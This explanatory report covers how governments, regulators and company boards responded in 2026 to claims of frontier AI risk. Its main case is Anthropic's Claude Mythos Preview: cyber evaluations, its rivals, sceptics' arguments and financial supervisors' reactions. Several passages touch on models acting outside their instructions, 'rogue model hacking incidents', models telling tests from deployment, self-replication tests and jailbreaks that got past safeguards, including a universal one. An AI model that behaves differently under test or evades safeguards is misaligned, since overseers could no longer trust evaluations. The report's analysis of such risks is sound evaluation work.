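# How governments, regulators and company boards respond to claims of frontier AI risk

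## What counts as a frontier AI risk claim, and who responds

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. They run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and can write software, operate other programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A risk claim is a public or private statement that such a model can cause serious harm, or help someone cause it. Governments and companies repeatedly reacted to such claims during 2026, sometimes within days. Officials called in executives, arranged tests and, in June, restricted access to two models that were already on sale. Most of the record comes from the United States and the United Kingdom.

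The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by what a system can do, with no threshold for size or computing power, so a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear. New models arrive faster than knowledge of their risks, which creates what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. How serious the dilemma is depends a good deal on the specific claim.

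### Four different claims

People who call a model dangerous may mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them often does little for the others.

People who claim that a frontier AI model poses a risk may mean that it can do a certain task under certain conditions. These ability claims are the easiest to check, because a tester can set the task, run the model several times and count the successes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and an average of 50% by late 2025. By then AISI had also tested its first model that could finish tasks that normally require ten years of experience. Some companies specify in advance which abilities would trigger a response. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how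 the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes an example from Google's 2024 safety framework: a model that can acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself.

A harm claim adds that the ability would hurt people in real use. For that to happen, someone with bad intentions has to get access to the model, and the defences against it have to fail. AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced and withheld in April 2026, illustrates the gap between ability and harm. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks but faced almost no defences, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to a striker scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives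 more general reasons for caution: real tasks have fuzzy goals, most assessments examine a single model in isolation, and few involve a representative number of human participants.

Trials with people come closer to real use. AISI found that the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). That is a much better reason for worry than a quiz score, though a written protocol is still some way from a weapon. AISI also acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do at their best.

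Safeguard claims concern the barriers that a developer builds around an ability. The usual evidence is a jailbreak, meaning a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so learning that a jailbreak exists adds little information. How much work it takes and what it unlocks matter more. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In June 2026, the US government believed it had learned of a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and the dispute was over what the jailbreak unlocked. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts Anthropic's reply that the jailbreak was narrow and the risk no different from that of models already on the market. The government and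 Anthropic could both have been right, since a jailbreak can be real and still add little risk.

Finally, conduct claims are claims that a model itself acts outside its instructions, without anyone misusing it. Researchers call the underlying tendency a propensity and try to measure it separately from ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats both as necessary for judging how likely harm is, and describes the science of measuring either as at an early stage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system's ability to complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it. For example, success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, yet AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

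That reassurance covered models released up to October 2025 and is now dated. In August 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* mentioned in passing "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents". Conduct is also the hardest of the four to test for. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment, which makes passing a test weaker evidence of good conduct than it used to be.

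Company announcements tend to mix the four kinds of claim. Anthropic's April announcement combined an ability claim (the model outdoes all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws) with a harm claim (the fallout for economies and national security "could be severe"). AISI's test supported the ability claim but provided little evidence for or against the harm claim.

### Who makes the claims, and what they stand to gain

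The developer usually speaks first, because it knows most about its own model. Disclosure can build trust, and some of it is now a legal duty. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice among the rules that require companies to report on severe risks. A warning is also publicity. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that Anthropic's Mythos announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else". When Anthropic later put a version with safeguards on general sale, the AI critic Gary Marcus accused it of playing the media in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*.

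Martin commented that organisations rarely suffer commercially by predicting calamity. Anthropic looks like an exception, although it is not clear that its warnings caused the restrictions it faced in June 2026. On 10 June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, and two days later the Commerce Department restricted the company's two newest models. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, said that Amodei had reaped what he sowed. But Just Security cites a Wall Street Journal report that traced the department's order to concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House.

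The word "rival" only partly fits Amazon. It develops frontier models and has its own safety framework for them, but its cloud business also belongs to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview for defensive security work. A company in that position may know a competitor's model unusually well, and it may gain if the government acts on what it says. But any precedent this sets can later be applied to the company itself. Rivals do not always try to benefit from a competitor's trouble. When the Department of Defense fell out with Anthropic in February, Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok stood to benefit, took the government's side, while OpenAI's Sam Altman defended Anthropic, according to *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

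The main reason to give government testers' findings more weight is that they have no product to sell, but they still have interests of their own. AISI saw Mythos Preview before the public did because Anthropic let it, and a tester that embarrasses developers may worry about losing early access. Presumably a body that looks for danger can also defend its budget more easily when it finds some. Security chiefs and vendors have a similar incentive. Swire pointed out that it is rational for them to stress the worst case, even when they privately expect far less.

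*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, asks what protects a developer, evaluator or government body that discloses a risk before a fix exists, and warns that without legal protection they may have strong reasons to keep quiet. A departing employee has the most to lose, with less legal support than any of them. Officials who hear from a former employee get inside knowledge, often with no documents to check it against. Leaked documents may be genuine, but nobody outside can tell who chose them or what the leaker left out.

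### Who responds, and with what

The bodies on the receiving end differ a lot in what they can do:

- Company boards decide how much risk a business accepts, and can make executives explain themselves.
- Legal and compliance departments turn laws and board decisions into internal rules, including rules on which AI tools staff may use.
- Financial supervisors, such as the Bank of England, oversee banks and can press them to test their defences.
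- AISI, founded in 2023, tests models and informs governments about what it finds.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department's model-testing unit.
- The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, decides which technologies need a licence before they go abroad or reach foreign nationals at home.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects US government secrets; The New York Times reported its request to two AI companies in December.
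- The Department of Defense is a large customer, and can refuse to buy.
- The White House directs the agencies, by executive order or by telephone.
- Congress can hold hearings, write letters and pass laws.

Few countries have an equivalent for everything on this list. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most relatively well supplied with institutions but weaker at technical evaluation and verification, so many governments have to rely on others to tell them what a model can do.

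The mildest response an institution can make is to bring people together and tell them what it knows. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that White House officials did this around the end of April, when they briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for vetting new models. A warning letter is a stronger response because it leaves a record that the recipient knew. Testing requires more, since the tester needs access to the model, and in the United States that access has formally been voluntary. President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May (covered by Mondaq), then signed an order on 2 June that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for engaging with developers before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises the order.

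Restriction limits who may use a model. The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using two of the company's models. Froman observed in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that US citizens kept access in theory. To comply, however, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The executive can lift a restriction as quickly as it imposes one. The Commerce Secretary lifted this one by letter after 18 days, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the "flip-flopping".

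Exclusion shuts a supplier out altogether. In the US, the Department of Defense can exclude a company as a security risk by designating it a supply-chain risk. Officials have typically reserved this designation for foreign adversaries, and *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) called its use against Anthropic unprecedented. Legislation comes last because it binds everyone and is hard to undo. By August, members of Congress had introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act.

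This ranking reflects formal force. In practice, a weaker instrument carries more weight when a stronger one backs it. Two weeks after the June directive, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that requests backed by such an example amount to licensing. The president's September agreement with six AI companies, the Accord, is also nonbinding, and the vice president presented it as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

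### The GPT-2 precedent

Governments used almost none of these instruments in 2019, when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, announced a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) and released only a much smaller version. The company feared misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It said it was not sure the decision was right, and suggested that governments monitor the technology's spread. This was mostly a harm claim, and OpenAI had little evidence for it. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told a House committee on 13 June that the company did not know how "to systematically generate evidence about the nature of this threat". The hearing dealt largely with faked video, and the Associated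 Press' *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019) described lawmakers and experts who agreed on the threat but had no ready answer to it. OpenAI's own chronology of the six months to August lists that testimony and no other dealings with a government. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Some researchers had thought the delay prudent and others had called it a stunt, as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) noted. In 2026 Anthropic, which Clark had co-founded, also withheld a model, Claude Mythos, shared it with chosen partners and was accused of showmanship. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* identifies the evidence as the big difference, since Anthropic could point to specific flaws in widely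 used software. The US government also responded differently, restricting two of Anthropic's later models within ten weeks of the Mythos announcement.

### Timeline, February to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces a supply-chain risk designation. | O'Brien and Toropin |
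| By 6 March | The Department of Defense makes the designation official. | O'Brien and Toropin |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release. | Scientific American |
| Mid-April | The Bank of England says that AI risk testing has intensified. | Scientific American |
| 5 May | The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. | Axios |
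| 21 May | The White House cancels the signing of an AI safety order. | Mondaq |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on voluntary engagement with developers before release. | Levi and colleagues |
| 5 June | The administration releases a national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11. | Just Security |
| 10 June | Amodei calls for mandatory third-party testing. | Just Security |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both. | Just Security |
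| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request. | Center for American Progress |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. | Chatham House |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. | Center for American Progress |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes its voluntary framework and does not publish it. | Center for American Progress |
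| 29 September | The White House unveils the Accord. | Robles |
| Early December | News breaks that the NSA has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. | The New York Times |

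## The claims about Claude Mythos Preview and how they were tested

### What Anthropic claimed on 7 April

Anthropic's best-known claim about Claude Mythos Preview is that it outdoes all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. That claim is hard to check as stated, but Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), also made more specific ones. It said that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's own developers do not know about. Many were critical, and they turned up in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not suggest that anyone was already attacking them. Anthropic also said that the model, without human steering, had found nearly all of the flaws described in detail and had built many exploits, which are working attacks that take advantage of a flaw.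 Finding a flaw and building an exploit are different skills, and much of the later disagreement came from confusing the two.

Anthropic also expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, Anthropic thought another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities.

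The published evidence was detailed but covered very few cases. One flaw, 27 years old, let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model had combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. A technical post also described a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Maintainers had already patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws, which is good evidence that the flaws were real but doesn't show that earlier models would have missed them.

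*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. But reproducing a vulnerability usually means making a program crash, which is well short of taking control of it. Anthropic's own researchers later acknowledged in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that no public exploit benchmark at the time of the launch was difficult enough to measure what the model could do.

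### What it withheld, and who got access

Anthropic withheld the model from general release and did not publish most of the evidence for its claims. In its technical post, Anthropic called the model "a watershed moment for security" but explained that it could not describe over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found. This was defensible, because publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but it left outsiders with very little to examine.

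As a partial substitute, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many of the flaws. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and changing the document changes the string. When Anthropic publishes its report on a flaw, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the one Anthropic committed to earlier. Until then, readers can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious. They also have to place some trust in Anthropic about the timing, because the commitment date on the disclosure ledger it now maintains comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than when the hash first appeared.

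Project Glasswing had 11 outside launch partners. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

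Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials, but its announcement gave no government a say in who could use it. The company suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work. It planned to develop safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first and offer models of Mythos's class to everyone later. In October it moved Glasswing's members into one tier of a broader access programme for security professionals.

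### AISI's first results

UK AISI published its findings on the model by mid-April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The 73% success rate at expert level came from capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025.

These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion requires many in sequence. To test a full attack, AISI used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack skills. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best,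 averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is only weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

UK AISI's ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model was also given network access and explicitly told to attack. UK AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it access, but the institute "cannot say for sure" whether well-defended networks would withstand an attack. The results may also understate the model's ability, because UK AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and the model was still improving when it reached the cap.

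The exercises also tested something different from what Anthropic had advertised. Anthropic's examples were unknown flaws in old, heavily inspected software, whereas the designers of AISI's range had deliberately included a route to the target. The results were good evidence that Mythos Preview was an unusually capable attacker, but they couldn't confirm the claim of thousands of vulnerabilities.

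### GPT-5.5 and the trouble with ten attempts

On 30 April AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same kinds of exercise. Willison (2026) noted that day that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but, unlike Mythos, generally available. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of expert tasks (±8.0 percentage points), compared with 68.6% (±8.7) for Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the gap on expert tasks was within the margin of error, and that the older GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored much lower, at 52.4% and 48.6%.

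AISI took this as a sign that cyber skill is a by-product of general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, withholding one model could only delay access to that skill until other companies' models improved in the same way. Anthropic had estimated the lead at six to 18 months, but on these exercises it lasted 23 days at most.

OpenAI put stricter safeguards on the public version and reserved a more permissive one for vetted defenders. But AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

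Mythos Preview now had two expert scores, 73% and 68.6%. Neither AISI's April post nor The Decoder's account explains the change. A newer version of the model was not the cause, because AISI first reported on one in May. A revised set of tasks or a fresh set of runs could explain the difference. All four expert scores published on 30 April are consistent with 105 attempts (for example, 21 tasks with five runs each), and with that many attempts the two Mythos figures would be only five attempts apart. The 68.6% score is the one to compare with GPT-5.5's 71.4%, since both come from the same exercise. Using the older 73% instead reverses the order of the two models.

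The range results are even less use for ranking them. Ten attempts give a rough idea of a success rate, and a confidence interval shows how rough. Wilson's formula is a standard choice for small samples. With success rate p in n attempts, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For Mythos Preview, p is 0.3 and n is 10, which gives (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For GPT-5.5, p is 0.2, which gives (0.392 ± 0.314)/1.384, or about 6% to 51%. The ranges overlap from about 11% to 51%. Two models that each had a 25% chance of success per attempt would get different scores over 10 attempts about four times in five. To distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 20% with reasonable reliability, AISI would have needed nearly 300 attempts with each model.

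The result gave no grounds for ranking Mythos above GPT-5.5. It also did not show that the two were equal, since rates of 50% for one and 15% for the other would also fit the data. Schneier (2026) went further than this evidence allows in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. AISI had found the models comparable at breaking into prepared targets, but had not measured how well either finds unknown flaws in real software.

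### A newer Mythos and a harder test

Many people concluded that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos by comparing it with an old version of Mythos. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in its development. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Glasswing's partners had been using this newer version since 7 April.

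UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for 6 of 10 is 31% to 83%, so even this result doesn't settle which model is better at the task by itself. The Cooling Tower result is more suggestive because no other model had completed it.

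AISI's smaller tasks had become too easy to tell the best models apart. Its narrow test suite included six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models were well above that trend, but the suite's tasks were too short to measure how far above.

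*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a harder test that appeared in the same month, measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in Chrome and many other programs, with V8's normal defences left on. The model receives the patch that fixed each flaw, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. It can then earn up to 16 marks, for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Software checks each mark, so a model cannot easily pass by claiming success.

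Most models could reach the flaw and often trigger a crash, but got little further. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so in the main test. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw, but only when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool.

Lee and Brumley work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works at the security company Bugcrowd, but the test was not fully independent. Cheng and colleagues explain that Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and passed the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. In July, CAISI provided an independent test by running its own version of ExploitBench. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), mainly a report on a Chinese model, gives Mythos Preview 57.2% of the available marks and GPT-5.5 40.7%, each ±1.1. GPT-5.5 scored higher on a separate set of capture-the-flag problems, with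 70.5% (±2.7) to Mythos Preview's 65.6% (±2.8).

Most of the earlier confusion arose because people looked at different tests. Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits but no better at capture-the-flag exercises. Its lead was also temporary. By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it, had completed it once in ten attempts.

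### The sceptics' case

Some critics, including Gary Marcus and the AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf, called the claims unsubstantiated or exaggerated from the start. Others saw the announcement as marketing, a charge that Gizmodo reported. The publicity had begun before the launch, when a draft post leaked. It warned that coming models would "far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The Decoder mentioned a more mundane possibility, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone.

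Any of these motives could be real without making the claims false. The criticism that the claims were unsubstantiated was stronger, at least in April, when outsiders could check only a handful of flaws, but it became less fair as more were checked. By 22 May, Anthropic had collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects. External firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. That rate of about 91% is high, but it may not hold for the other 21,119 if the reviewed ones were not typical.

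The most influential technical objection came from AISLE, a company with a competing system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Within two days of the announcement, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE had given the FreeBSD flaw Anthropic showcased to eight small or cheap models. All eight spotted it, including the smallest, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. If a model that cheap can find the flaw, it is hard to see why Anthropic had to keep access to Mythos restricted.

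But AISLE had given the models only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, with some added context, and asked whether that code had security problems. Most of the work in finding an unknown flaw is deciding where to look among a very large number of files, and this test skipped that step. Fort acknowledged that the test did not show small models could discover and exploit the flaw from start to finish. He argued that a well-designed system around the model can narrow the search, so the system matters more than the model. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but AISLE sells such a system and has a commercial interest in promoting it.

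A reader then raised a second problem, that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability after the flaw had been fixed. AISLE tested six models three times each on the patched code and updated its article on 9 April. Only one model gave the right answer every time, and three were wrong every time. A model that always answers "vulnerable" will spot every real flaw, so eight out of eight is much weaker evidence of skill than it sounds. The models also differed sharply on the subtler OpenBSD flaw, which only one of the eight explained in full.

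Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a more realistic test for *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published on 17 April. It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. None gave a fully correct answer, but GPT-5.4 identified the right FreeBSD function and part of the mechanism in 2 of 8 attempts, and Opus 4.6 reached the right function in 7 of 8 after first naming something else.

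The models did far better when given only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight attempts. Semgrep's results partly support both sides. Pointing a model to the right place helps a great deal, as AISLE had argued, but the other models mostly failed without that help. Neither company ran Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so both could compare their results only with Anthropic's account of its performance.

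XBOW, a security firm that did have access to Mythos Preview, called it "a major advance" and found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported. XBOW also pointed out that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. An attacker with a fixed budget might reasonably have chosen GPT-5.5, which was already on sale.

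On 11 June, Epoch AI tried to bring all the public evidence together in an index of about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). Many of the scores came from the developers' own reports, so the index depends partly on their honesty and methods. Still, CAISI's figures in July pointed the same way.

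Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. Glasswing's partners reported many more flaws after April, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to look for them, and an older model with that budget might have found plenty. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Curl is only one project, and an unusually clean one, so it can't settle the matter, but it is a fairly direct test of what Mythos adds after other AI tools have scanned the code. Epoch thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

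The evidence supports Anthropic's case for caution better than it supports the headline claim. The strongest evidence to emerge was that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working attacks, which was the danger Anthropic most needed to show. It is still unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws.

### What a careful official could have known

Officials did not have all of this evidence when they had to decide. Someone who had read everything public could have known the following on each date:

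- 7 April: The showcase flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux were real, because their maintainers had fixed them. The claim about thousands more came from a company that stood to gain from it. This was enough to justify asking for access to the model and telling organisations to install updates faster, but it gave no basis for estimating how likely a serious attack was.
- 15 April: A government tester had seen the model take over a small, undefended network in some of its attempts. AISLE had shown that cheap models could recognise at least one of the showcase flaws when someone pointed them at the right code, and that most of them raised false alarms about the fixed version.
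- 30 April: Another company was already selling a model that did about as well on AISI's exercises, and AISI had got past its safeguards after six hours' work. Restricting Mythos Preview alone could no longer keep that level of skill away from attackers.
- 12 June: Mythos Preview had a substantial lead in building exploits and an uncertain one in finding flaws. Its successor, Mythos 5, had been out for three days and was modestly better, mostly by Anthropic's own measurements. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5.5 was still almost four weeks away, and AISI had yet to publish a test of either company's model against a network that someone was defending.

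## Treasury, central banks and financial supervisors

### The meeting of 7 April

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest US banks to the Treasury building in Washington. Reporters learned what the two had said only from people who asked not to be named. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar future models, and to take precautions to defend their systems. Bloomberg did not report any more specific request, such as a deadline or a list of software to fix.

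Five chief executives attended: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, the only one of the six banks among Project Glasswing's launch partners, could not attend. Regulators class all six as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could damage the wider financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system and had nothing to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

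Two facts count against reading the meeting as an instant reaction to the press release. MPA's *Powell, Bessent convene banks over AI concerns* reported that the executives were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the biggest banks. Anthropic had also briefed senior officials before the release. It told CNBC that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with CAISI and with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps US organisations defend their networks. *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, called the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". The response lag was therefore zero days from the public claim but longer from the private one, and nobody has disclosed how much longer. Bloomberg's sources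 said that officials arranged the meeting at short notice, which is compatible with this account because the executives were already in town.

The officials seem to have relied mainly on Anthropic's word. The first independent test results, from AISI, came about a week later, and Bloomberg mentioned no government test behind the warning. None of Anthropic's published examples involved a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser attack that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The warning was still relevant to banks, because they run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else.

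Bloomberg broke the story on 9 April, and a Treasury spokesperson confirmed the meeting on 10 April, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*. The same day, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement had presented the decision as its own. The Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account* reports that Bessent later called the model "a step change" and predicted that other companies would follow.

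### Other central banks take it up

The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms on 10 April to discuss Mythos. Bloomberg also cited a Telegraph report that the Bank of England would meet the heads of banks and insurers.

The following week, finance ministers and central bankers came to Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Mythos dominated the discussions, although most attendees had expected to talk about the Middle East, private credit and government debt, according to a Financial Times report that ran in The Irish Times as *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, a global body of regulators, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, president of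 the European Central Bank (ECB), praised Anthropic as responsible but said no governance framework existed for such models.

Few of the Europeans had been able to test the model. Many supervisors were about to write to banks about it, though neither they nor those banks had used it. Large US banks, including Morgan Stanley and BNY, were already working with it by then, and Dimon said that it "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". A European bank executive said that Anthropic's claims were obviously serious if true, "but it is too early to know".

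### What supervisors put in writing

Supervisors in at least six jurisdictions sent firms written advice or expectations between April and July. Most of it covered things banks should already have been doing: keeping a list of the software they run, fixing flaws quickly, limiting who can reach which systems, checking suppliers, and rehearsing recovery from an attack. The main change was in pace, because monthly updates may be too slow if a model shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it.

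Several of the documents state that they create no new obligations. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury told firms in a joint statement that they "need to take action", but a footnote said the statement was not intended to introduce new expectations. The statement also said that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, a stronger claim than AISI's tests against undefended targets could support. The European Supervisory Authorities, three EU bodies that coordinate national regulators, attached a long table of possible measures to *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) and noted that it created no additional requirements.

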